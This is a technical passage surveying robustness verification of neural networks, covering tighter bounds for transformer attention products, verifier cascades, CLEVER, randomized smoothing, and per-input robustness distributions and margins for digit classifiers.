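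Noise in a single word can change both factors of a product qk. The product is then a curved surface over two varying numbers, and a linear verifier has to enclose it between planes. A ReLU depends on only one varying number, so two lines enclose it.

If q and k both range from 0 to 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k, so q and k are both valid upper planes. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, and the plane k is much closer, at 0.2 instead of 0.9. When the two values are swapped, the plane q is closer. An earlier verifier, from *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi and colleagues, 2020), always uses q.

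Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes. The lower of them at each point is

min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k).

Only the ReLU keeps this expression from being linear. Replacing it with its lower line α(q − k) gives the bound

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk.

This weighted average of the two planes is valid for every α from 0 to 1 because an average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound. In general, when q ranges from q₁ to q₂ and k ranges from k₁ to k₂, the two upper planes are k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂ and k₁q + q₂k − q₂k₁. Lower bounds on the product work the same way. For the softmax, the verifier bounds the exponentials and the division with straight lines, which leaves another product to bound.

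Liu and colleagues choose α in two ways. One, r-BuFFeT, sets it to 0 or 1 for each product, depending on whether the added ReLU's input can go further below zero or above it. As written, their formulas always produce a tie, because that input ranges from −(q₂ − q₁)(k₂ − k₁) to +(q₂ − q₁)(k₂ − k₁). Since r-BuFFeT's results differ from those of the earlier verifier, the program probably computes narrower ranges or sets α to 1 when there is a tie.

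Their o-BuFFeT instead treats every α as adjustable. It computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead, then raises that bound by adjusting the α values with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. It stops as soon as the bound is positive, because a positive bound proves robustness at the chosen ε.

### Certified radii for sentiment classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten transformers that label text as positive or negative. Five classify sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and five classify Yelp reviews. Each group of five has standard transformers with one, two, three and six layers, plus TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Accuracy is 81% to 83% on SST and 91% to 92% on Yelp.

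Each of the 140 tasks per model perturbs one word's vector, and ε limits the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). The search for the largest certified ε again uses doubling and halving, starting at 0.01. But here a check may fail just because the bounds are too loose, so the search gives no upper limit on the tolerance.

The radii rose most for the deeper networks, where looseness in the bounds builds up from layer to layer. With one layer, the new versions certified about as much noise as the earlier verifier or slightly more. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified up to 1.8 times as much and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. So for some texts, the earlier radius was less than a third of the true tolerance.

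The larger radii took much longer to compute. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Model | Earlier verifier | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, SST | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 6 layers, SST | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| 6 layers, Yelp | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long as the earlier verifier, because each optimisation step takes about as long as one run of that verifier.

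Setting every α to 0 reproduces the earlier verifier, so the best choice of α can't do worse. But o-BuFFeT certified a smaller radius in one case, on the three-layer Yelp model, because the optimiser failed to find good values. In another example, the optimiser started from random slopes and needed about 600 steps to overtake the earlier verifier's bound. Liu and colleagues plan to start from the earlier verifier's slopes, which should avoid most such failures.

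Better bounds on products remove only part of the looseness. On the three-layer SST model at a fixed ε, o-BuFFeT improved the lower bound on the correct class's lead by an average of 0.5%. Wei and colleagues' tighter softmax bound improved it by 1.2%, and combining the two improved it by 1.6%.

These radii are also hard to interpret for actual text. The noise can move a word's vector anywhere within a distance ε, but most vectors in that region don't belong to any word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region may contain few meaningful substitutes. A proof covers any synonym whose vector lies within ε, but the nearest synonym may be farther away.

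### How loose the bounds on attention are

Larger certified radii show that the earlier bounds were loose, but not how loose the new ones are. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this question for single attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own queries, keys and values. It covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

Ataei proves that the product of query and key causes the difficulty, not the softmax alone. The worst case can be computed in polynomial time if the query is fixed and only the other words vary, but the problem becomes NP-hard with as few as two words if the query varies too. This supports Liu and colleagues' decision to work on the products, even though the tighter softmax bound helped more in their small comparison.

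Fixing the query let Ataei compare the bounds with exact worst cases. A new method that bounds the products and the attention weights jointly was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Its error also shrinks roughly with the square of the noise.

Verifiers such as CROWN lose accuracy because they bound one operation at a time and add up the worst cases, although there may be no single perturbation that causes them all. The loss can be large in normalisation layers, which rescale a word's vector by its variance. When the noise is limited in ℓ2, bounding the 768 entries of a GPT-2 vector separately overstates the quadratic part of the change in variance by a factor of 767. Liu and colleagues' transformers avoid this problem because their normalisation leaves out the variance, but results for them may not carry over to standard models.

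The tighter method is slow. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds per head for the fifth word of a text and 382 seconds for the thirteenth. It also bounds only the output of one head in one chosen direction, so it does not yet certify a whole classifier.

### Between the proof and the attack

An input's robustness is unknown when a verifier can't certify it and an attack can't break it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of these undecided inputs depends on the verifier. The paper uses two digit classifiers with 500 hidden neurons, each trained to be robust by a different method. One verifier uses linear programming (LP) and is fast. The other uses semidefinite programming (SDP), which also constrains products of neuron values and usually gives tighter bounds, but takes about five and a half hours per image at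 ε = 0.1.

The results for the first classifier, Grad-NN, are as follows, with PGD as the attack.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Certified by LP | Certified by SDP | Certified by at least one | Broken by PGD | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 58% | 6% |

LP alone would leave 48% of the images undecided at ε = 0.1 and 70% at 0.15. The SDP verifier settles nearly all of them. The reported shares are all even percentages, which suggests a sample of 50 images. At ε = 0.25, the share certified by at least one verifier equals the sum of the two verifiers' shares, so no image was certified by both. Maleki and colleagues explain that the SDP solver often fails to converge on some inputs, and a looser verifier can then succeed.

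They therefore run LP first and use SDP only for the images that LP can't certify. At ε = 0.1 this cascade certifies the same 88% of images in 42% less time.

The LP results also rank the two classifiers misleadingly. At ε = 0.1, LP certifies 42% of images for Grad-NN and 82% for LP-NN, the second classifier, whose training used a closely related LP bound. But the SDP proofs put Grad-NN's robust accuracy at 88% or more, while PGD breaks LP-NN on 12% of images, so LP-NN's robust accuracy is at most 88%. Grad-NN is therefore at least as robust as LP-NN at this noise bound. (This comparison leaves out the SDP results for LP-NN, which match those for Grad-NN in every share and running time and may be a copying error.)

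*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks whose robustness can be proved by hand. In one set of 14 cases, the neurons come in pairs. Either neuron in a pair can switch off within the noise bound, but never both at once, so a verifier that treats them separately gets loose bounds. With a limit of ten minutes per case, PyRAT certified all 14, α,β-CROWN certified 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

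Some verifiers also reported counterexamples that did not exist, for instance when Troxell and colleagues set ε to 99.9% of the exact tolerance. They attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances in the programs. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, they found a bug that made one popular verifier certify some of them as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

A certified radius depends on both the network and the verifier. Radii from different verifiers therefore can't be used to rank networks, and even comparisons made with a single verifier can be biased toward a network whose training suits that verifier's bounds. Showing that one network tolerates more noise than another on a given input requires a certified radius for the first that is larger than a perturbation known to change the second's classification.

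### CLEVER, an estimate without a proof

CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates the tolerance instead of proving it, so it works on networks too large for most verifiers. The estimate is based on a sound argument. If the correct class leads by g, and this lead never falls faster than L per unit of noise within some region around the input, then no error in that region is closer to the input than g/L. For the linear classifier with score 2x₁ − x₂, the lead at (3, 2) is 4 and L is 3 in ℓ∞, which gives the exact tolerance of 4/3.

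The steepest slope L of a deep network is unknown, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes the slope at many random points in the region, in batches, and keeps the largest value from each batch. If the slope has an upper limit, extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes how these largest values are distributed. CLEVER fits this distribution to the batch maxima and uses its upper end as the estimate of L.

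Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. Some networks have gradient masking, meaning that their slopes are near zero almost everywhere and drop steeply in a few places. This distorts the results of both CLEVER and attacks that follow the slope. An example is the earlier one-input classifier, whose score is flat except for a narrow dip between 100 and 101. If the sampled region extends 1,000 in each direction from the input 100, the dip covers only 1/2,000 of it. A thousand random points miss the dip about 60% of the time, and CLEVER then measures a slope of zero and estimates the tolerance at 1,000 or more, when the true value is 0.25.

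Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). If the masking comes from a step with no useful slope, such as rounding the input, they compute slopes using a smooth approximation of that step. They demonstrated this on a 121-layer network. The method helps when the user knows which step hides the slope, but the general objection remains because random points can still miss the steepest place. A CLEVER score is therefore best read as an estimate of the tolerance and should not appear in a comparison as a certified radius.

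### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain guarantees for large networks by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the original network gives the correct answer with probability p under this noise, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier in the two-class case is robust up to the ℓ2 radius

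R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The formula follows from the worst case among classifiers that are correct with probability p under the noise. A shift of length r does the most harm to a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Its probability of a correct answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which exceeds one half when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof does not depend on the network's layers, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

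The probability p has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius, however robust the classifier is. If the classifier labels all of 100,000 noisy copies correctly, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. In the example of the one-input classifier with the narrow dip, noise with σ = 10 lands in the part of the dip that causes errors only 2% of the time, so p is 0.98 and the certified radius is about 20, but the original network still fails at 0.25. Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore has to use the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each answer.

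Smoothing radii, measured in ℓ2, are also hard to compare with the ℓ∞ radii of most verifiers. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of 28ε, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees robustness only up to about 0.04 per pixel when all pixels can change.

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius over the test inputs, counting misclassified ones as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proving that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" has p = 1 on every picture of a cat, so its radius there is limited only by the number of samples used to estimate p. Its average can therefore be high even though it gets every dog wrong.

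Improving on inputs that are already easy can also raise the average more than improving on hard ones. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to an input's radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.13. Sun and colleagues found that training methods that had raised the average made classifiers less robust on hard inputs. They reached a record average on a standard set of small photographs with methods that included discarding the hard images during training. They recommend reporting how p is distributed over the test inputs instead of the average.

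## Twelve digit classifiers measured input by input

An average tolerance can hide fragile inputs in ordinary classifiers as well as smoothed ones. Bosman and colleagues therefore measured the tolerance of 12 digit classifiers one input at a time and studied how it varied. They call this spread a robustness distribution.

The 12 networks use ReLUs, have between about 100 and 3,000 hidden neurons, and were trained on MNIST in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. Other researchers had already used them widely, which makes it less likely that Bosman and colleagues picked them to suit a result. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and removed those the network misclassifies without noise, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. They measured noise in the ℓ∞ norm, with 200 possible bounds from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

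### What a single robust accuracy hides

Suppose one network has four inputs with tolerances of 0.013, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.016, and another has four with 0.013, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12. Both have a robust accuracy of 100% at a noise bound of 0.012. At 0.04, the first network drops to 0% and the second to 75%. Robust accuracy at a given bound is the share of inputs whose tolerance is higher than that bound, so the robustness distribution contains the robust accuracy at every bound.

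Two of the 12 networks swap ranks: "net" and relu_4_1024, which has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The table gives the share of correctly classified training images on which each network is robust.

| Noise bound | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

Many studies use a bound of 0.012, and anyone who checked only that bound would choose net over relu_4_1024. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured both networks again on about 1,000 images in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. At 0.012, net scored 94.8% and relu_4_1024 scored 93.9%, but at 0.04 net fell to 40.4% and relu_4_1024 only to 71.9%.

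The smallest tolerance in a sample is an equally poor summary, because a single image determines it, as a single patient did in the medical datasets. For net_256x4, which has four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the smallest tolerance was 0.001 on the training images and 0.011 on the test images. The averages were much closer, at 0.072 and 0.067. This is one reason to prefer a low quantile such as the robustness margin.

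### Two checks at a time

When each tolerance is found by halving, a single slow check holds up the whole search, and nobody knows in advance how long a check will take. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which runs k checks on the same image at once, each at a different noise bound.

With k = 2, the two bounds divide the remaining range into three roughly equal parts. A proof at the higher bound or a counterexample at the lower one settles both checks, so the search cancels the other check if it is still running. For an image with a tolerance of 0.038, the search might go as follows.

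| Round | Checks running | First verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 and 0.267 | counterexample at 0.133 | cancel 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.045 and 0.089 | counterexample at 0.045 | cancel 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.015 and 0.029 | robust at 0.029 | cancel 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.035 and 0.039 | robust at 0.035 | keep 0.039 running, start 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.037 and 0.039 | robust at 0.037 | wait for 0.039, which gives a counterexample |

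The search records the largest bound with a proof, here 0.037, which is normally less than 0.002 below the true tolerance.

Each check had a limit of one hour. A check that times out doesn't settle whether the network is robust at that bound, so the search has to try other bounds on either side. Suppose the verifier proves robustness at 0.003, times out at 0.005, 0.007 and 0.009, and finds a counterexample at 0.011. The search records 0.003, although the true tolerance could be more than three times as high. Bosman and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the distance between the recorded value and the smallest bound with a counterexample. The gap here is 0.008, and without time-outs it would be 0.002.

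This seldom mattered on the 12 networks. With k = 2, only 61 of the 2,301 inputs had an unresolved check inside the gap. The costs for different values of k, averaged over the training images, were as follows.

| Checks at once (k) | Checks per input | Elapsed time per input | Processor time per input | Checks that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 9,781 s | 10,162 s | 38.8% |
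| 2 | 11.78 | 6,717 s | 12,750 s | 1.0% |
| 4 | 18.33 | 5,574 s | 19,582 s | 0.7% |
| 8 | 28.51 | 4,433 s | 27,234 s | 0.3% |
| 16 | 22.46 | 5,878 s | 15,657 s | 0.8% |

Running two checks at once (k = 2) cut the elapsed time by 31% and raised the processor time by 25%. Bosman and colleagues recommend k = 2 to keep the number of checks low. But ordinary halving (k = 1) needs at most eight checks for 200 bounds if every check ends in a verdict. It averaged almost 13 here because nearly five checks per input ran out of memory. Without those failures the average would have been about 7.8, well below the 11.78 for k = 2. The failures may also account for part of the difference in elapsed time. It is unclear why they were so common with k = 1, since a check that runs alone should have the most memory.

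Even with k = 2, the search took almost two hours per image on average, or 4,283 hours of elapsed time for all 2,301 images.

### Reusing the work of an earlier check

Checks take longest near the tolerance, where they matter most to the search. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten these checks by warm starting, which means reusing a solver's earlier work on a similar problem.

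They wrote each check as a mixed-integer program. For each branch, the solver computes a limit on how far a wrong class's score can exceed the correct one's. In their formulation, a new noise bound changes only the range allowed for each pixel. The old limit for a branch is a linear formula in those ranges, so the solver can insert the new ranges and get a valid limit without solving the branch again. It then needs to solve only the branches where the new limit is too loose.

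The experiments used three of the 12 networks, ten test images and a limit of one hour per check. Starting from scratch, the solver timed out on 474 of 798 checks. The effect of warm starting varied greatly with the verdicts.

| Earlier check and new check | Average time from scratch | Average time with warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Both robust, net | 538 s | 16 s |
| Both robust, net_256x2 | 730 s | 83 s |
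| Both robust, net_256x4 | 503 s | 21 s |
| Both with a counterexample, net_256x2 | 142 s | 731 s |

Reusing work from a different image also saved time, with average savings of 82% to 96%. Reusing work from a different network saved 64% on average but made 43 of 133 checks slower.

The number of time-outs that warm starting resolved is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 300 of the 474 but the entries in its table add up to 255. Every timed-out check that the table lists under a changed noise bound was solved, so the averages probably leave out checks that timed out again.

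The solver, an open-source program called SYMPHONY, is also much weaker than a specialised verifier. It doesn't run an attack to search for counterexamples, and it timed out on most checks where one probably existed. In the study of 12 networks, the verifier timed out on only 1.4% of its checks with k = 2 and the same one-hour limit. The difference is large, even though that study had fewer checks close to the tolerance. Warm starting may therefore save a good verifier much less time, but Bosman and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

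### Do the tolerances follow a known curve?

If tolerances always followed the same type of distribution, a hundred images would be enough to predict how many inputs fail at any noise bound. Bosman and colleagues tested whether they follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The values themselves are never negative, and most are fairly low, with a long tail of high ones.

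Bosman and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every ε, the test compares the share of inputs whose tolerance is at most ε with the share the curve predicts, and it rejects the curve if the largest difference is too big to attribute to chance. At the 5% significance level, it rejected a log-normal curve for only one of the 12 networks, net_256x4. Bosman and colleagues suggest that the log-normal shape may be linked to the slopes of ordinarily trained networks, which are also nearly log-normal, but they have no proof.

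A curve that passes this test can still be wrong. With 100 images, the standard test rejects a curve only if it differs from the data by more than about 14 percentage points somewhere. That threshold assumes the curve was chosen in advance. A curve fitted to the same images lies closer to them, so the threshold should be about 9 points. If Bosman and colleagues used the standard threshold with their fitted curves, the test was too lenient.

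When they measured another 400 training images for five of the networks, the test no longer accepted a log-normal curve, even though the new distributions looked much like the old ones. They argue that the test becomes too strict with large samples and with values on a grid. The grid may well play a part, because many images share the same recorded value and the measured curve rises in steps. But a larger sample mainly allows the test to detect smaller differences, here about 7 points instead of 14. The rejection therefore suggests that the log-normal curve is only an approximation.

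The log-normal approximation is worst for the least tolerant inputs, which matter most for safety. The network relu_9_200 passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and its training images have an average tolerance of 0.072 with a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with these values predicts a tolerance below 0.005 for about one image in seven million. The lowest value recorded among 95 images was 0.003, which means a tolerance below 0.005 unless a time-out lowered the recorded value. One such image has little effect on the test result because it shifts the measured curve by only about one percentage point.

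Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, had earlier reported normally distributed radii for most of their networks. They wanted to catch errors while a classifier is in use. Misclassified inputs usually have much smaller radii than correctly classified ones, so a system could refuse to answer when the radius is small. On one digit classifier, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of the misclassified images and only 3% of the correctly classified ones.

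The two results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues mostly used an incomplete verifier, so their curves describe certified radii. On a small network where they could also compute near-exact tolerances, the nonzero radii ranged from 44% to 100% of the tolerance, and this variation can give the radii a differently shaped distribution from the tolerances. For that network, their test rejected a normal distribution at the 5% level (p = 0.033).

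A normal curve can't be exactly right either, because it includes negative values and tolerance can't be negative. For "nn", the least tolerant of the 12 networks, a normal curve with the measured average and standard deviation would put about 9% of the images below zero. For net_256x4 it would put only 2% below zero, too few to rule the curve out with 100 images. Several curves can fit the middle of such a sample, so counting the fragile inputs directly is safer than calculating their number from a curve.

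### Training images, test images and other networks

Bosman and colleagues used a version of the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how much noise each of the 12 networks tolerates on its training images and on new ones. They found no significant difference for any network and conclude that the training images are enough to judge a network's robustness.

With fewer than 100 images in each group, however, this test misses differences of up to almost 20 percentage points. The average tolerance was lower on the test images for ten networks, equal for two and higher for none. The difference was typically about 0.005, less than a tenth of the average tolerance. All the networks were evaluated on the same two sets of images, so the test images may simply have been a little harder.

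In the per-digit study, which had about ten times as many images, Bosman and colleagues found a significant difference in tolerance between training and test images for the network called net but not for the other two. When they compared each digit separately, seven of the 30 comparisons were significant, whereas chance would produce one or two. Tolerances on training images are therefore a good first estimate for new images, but not a substitute for measuring the new images directly.

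Whether an image is fragile also depends on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by tolerance on each network and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the training images, the correlation averaged 0.55 over all pairs of networks. The rankings correlated most (0.82) for relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, which have the same number of layers, and least (0.18) for net and relu_4_1024.

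On the test images, the average correlation fell to 0.39. Bosman and colleagues infer that training makes networks treat the same training images alike, and that this carries over only partly to new images. Some images are thus harder for most networks, but an image's tolerance on one network poorly predicts its tolerance on another. The counterexamples also differed, and networks often mistook the same image for different digits.

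### Differences between digits

The leukemia classifier made nearly all its errors on one class, but the evidence came from a handful of patients. Bosman and colleagues compared digits using far more data, with 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. They used three networks (net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024) and searched for tolerances up to 0.8.

On the test images, about four fifths of all pairs of digits had significantly different robustness distributions on the same network, compared with the one in twenty or so expected by chance. Accuracy without noise does not reveal these differences. The network net correctly classifies between 96.8% and 99.0% of the test images of every digit, yet its tolerances still differ from digit to digit. On relu_4_1024, accuracy varies more, from 82.9% for the digit 8 to 99.7% for the digit 1.

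One network can tolerate more noise than another on one digit but less on a different digit. If errors on some classes are more serious, the choice between two networks should depend on their tolerances for those classes.

How dangerous an error is can also depend on which wrong answer the network gives. Reading a 130 km/h speed limit as a stop sign is more dangerous than reading it as 120 km/h. Bosman and colleagues therefore took images of the digit 9 and measured how much noise it takes to make a network misread them as each of the other nine digits. The amount differed significantly between most target digits, and also between networks for the same target. For the target 6, the values on net seemed to form three separate clusters, which nobody has explained yet.

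These results come from three small networks and one dataset. Bosman and colleagues call the work preliminary and had begun to repeat it with traffic signs.

### What adversarial training does to the distribution

Adversarial training could raise the tolerance of every input or only of those that were already tolerant. Bosman and colleagues retrained four networks: nn and relu_4_1024 for digits, and two fully connected networks, with 6 and 7 layers, for German traffic signs. They trained against two attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the slope.

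The table shows the range that contains the average tolerance on the test images. The lower end is the average recorded value, and the upper end is that value plus the average verification gap.

| Network | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, nn | 0.031–0.033 | 0.174–0.177 | 0.268–0.271 |
| Digits, relu_4_1024 | 0.073–0.076 | 0.223–0.226 | 0.290–0.293 |
| Traffic signs, 6 layers | 0.008–0.013 | 0.023–0.042 | 0.027–0.032 |
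| Traffic signs, 7 layers | 0.007–0.017 | 0.014–0.042 | 0.015–0.044 |

(For the two digit networks with ordinary training, another table in the paper gives slightly lower averages, 0.027 and 0.068.)

The tolerance distributions of the digit networks shifted upwards as a whole, but the most fragile images gained much less than the average. On relu_4_1024, PGD training quadrupled the average tolerance, while the lowest recorded tolerance rose only from 0.005 to 0.007.

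The distributions also leave out images that a network misclassifies without noise, and PGD training produced more of these. It lowered the accuracy of relu_4_1024 from 94.1% to 78.2%, whereas FGSM training raised it to 97.8%. Of the 100 test images, the PGD version classified 77 correctly and the FGSM version classified all 100 correctly. If misclassified images count as having zero tolerance, both versions have an average tolerance of about 0.22, and the apparent advantage of PGD training disappears.

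For traffic signs, time-outs make the results less certain. On the 6-layer network, the ranges for ordinary and adversarial training don't overlap, so adversarial training did raise the average tolerance, but accuracy fell from 80% to about 60%. On the 7-layer network, the ranges overlap slightly, so the proofs alone don't establish an improvement. In that network, 63% of the images had unresolved checks inside the gap after ordinary training and 85% after PGD training.

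CIFAR-10 photographs were even harder to check. On a fully connected network with ordinary training, no check finished for 30% of the test images. This share rose to 51% after adversarial training with FGSM and to 62% with PGD. Bosman and colleagues therefore excluded this network from their further analysis.

Adversarial training had mixed results on convolutional digit networks. One, convMedG, had an average tolerance between 0.127 and 0.143 after ordinary training. PGD training with noise of up to 0.3 raised this to between 0.288 and 0.324, and accuracy rose from 98.6% to 98.8%. PGD training with noise of up to 0.1 gave a range of 0.133 to 0.186, which overlaps with the range for ordinary training. Almost every image had unresolved checks in both adversarially trained versions, so better verifiers might still show that training with noise of up to 0.1 improved tolerance.

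Adversarial training generally made the networks harder to verify. For nn, timeouts rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM training and to 178 with PGD training. Carlini and colleagues had seen the opposite, as Reluplex finished more searches on their adversarially trained network. Their networks were much smaller and they used a different verifier, so neither result is a general rule.

The log-normal shape also didn't hold consistently. On the test images, the tolerances of both digit networks passed the statistical test for it after ordinary training but failed after either kind of adversarial training. The results were reversed for the 6-layer traffic sign network. A curve that fits a network's tolerances may therefore not fit them after the network is retrained.

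## Deciding which of two networks tolerates more noise

People usually compare two networks by reducing each robustness distribution to a single number, and the choice of number can determine which network ranks higher. Suppose that on the same five inputs, network A has tolerances of 0.01, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, and network B has tolerances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.15. B has the higher mean (0.07 versus 0.05), but A has the higher median (0.06 versus 0.03).

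Besides the smallest tolerance, mean tolerance and robust accuracy, one can compare two statistics from *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016). Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose tolerance is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average tolerance of those inputs, and a smaller value is worse because the errors lie closer to the inputs. The table also includes the robustness margin, which is the largest ε that all but a chosen share of inputs tolerate.

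| Summary | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tolerance | 0.01 | 0.02 | B |
| Mean tolerance | 0.05 | 0.07 | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 80% | 40% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Adversarial frequency at 0.04 | 20% | 60% | A |
| Adversarial severity at 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.027 | B |
| Robustness margin, if one input in five may fail | 0.05 | 0.03 | A |

B has the higher mean only because of two very tolerant inputs, and such inputs can inflate the average certified radius in the same way. Severity ignores them, but it can get worse when a network improves. If retraining raised B's two tolerances of 0.03 to 0.05, only the input with tolerance 0.02 would still fail at 0.04, and the severity would fall from 0.027 to 0.02. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important of their two statistics and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

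### The robustness margin

Kielhöfer and colleagues introduced the robustness margin to make networks easier to compare. They suggest 5% as a common choice for the share of inputs allowed to fail, and a smaller share for tasks where errors have serious consequences. At 5%, the margin is the 5% quantile of the robustness distribution, taken over only the inputs that the network classifies correctly without noise.

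Robust accuracy and the margin come from the same curve. If the 5% margin is 0.03, the robust accuracy at 0.03 is 95%. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that a permitted share of failures is easier to choose than a noise bound, because quality control already uses such shares. That is true for many products, but a laboratory that knows its instrument is accurate to within 2% already has a noise bound and can use robust accuracy directly. The ranking can also depend on the permitted share. If three of the five inputs may fail, the margins are 0.06 for A and 0.12 for B, so B ranks higher.

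### Estimating the margin from a sample

We can compute a confidence interval for the margin without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Suppose we have measured 100 tolerances and want the 5% margin. Each tolerance has a 5% chance of lying below the true margin, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. The probability that at most one lies below is 3.7%, and the probability that 11 or more do is 1.1%. The remaining 95.1% of the time, between 2 and 10 lie below the margin, so the 2nd and 11th smallest tolerances are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

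The other estimator in the study by Kielhöfer and colleagues assumes that the tolerances are log-normal. It works in three steps.

1. Take the natural logarithm of every tolerance.
2. Compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of these logarithms.
3. Estimate the 5% margin as e^(m − 1.645s), because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean.

The ends of the confidence interval come from replacing 1.645 with two values from the noncentral t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in both m and s. With 100 inputs, these values are about 1.99 and 1.37.

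For example, if e^m is 0.06 and s is 0.5, the estimated margin is 0.026 and the interval runs from 0.022 to 0.030. In a typical sample of 100 from the same log-normal distribution, the 2nd and 11th smallest tolerances are about 0.021 and 0.032, so the log-normal assumption makes the interval roughly 30% narrower. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, the assumption roughly halves the number of inputs needed for a given width.

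The formula printed in the paper averages the tolerances themselves, although the text says to take logarithms. In this example, the printed formula would give a margin of about 1, the entire brightness range of a pixel. The margins that Kielhöfer and colleagues plot are below 0.1, so their program presumably took logarithms.

### How many inputs a comparison needs

Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both estimators on three of the 12 digit classifiers measured by Bosman and colleagues. They chose relu_4_1024 because it had the largest average tolerance, net because it had the largest minimum, and net_256x4 as a more typical network. For each network, they had the tolerances of up to 1,000 images, found by repeated checks with a complete verifier. They drew samples of 10 to 850 of these tolerances, 1,000 times for each sample size, and counted how often the confidence intervals of two networks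 did not overlap.

On real networks, too, the mean favours relu_4_1024 and the minimum favours net. At a permitted share of 5%, these two networks tied on margin, and both had a higher margin than net_256x4. The log-normal estimator needed about 100 inputs to identify the better network reliably, while the distribution-free one needed at least 200, which matches the saving in inputs expected from theory.

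With both estimators, the intervals overlapped much more often than the comparison picked the wrong network. The comparison rule is itself conservative. If two networks have equal margins and their 95% intervals are about equally wide, the intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time.

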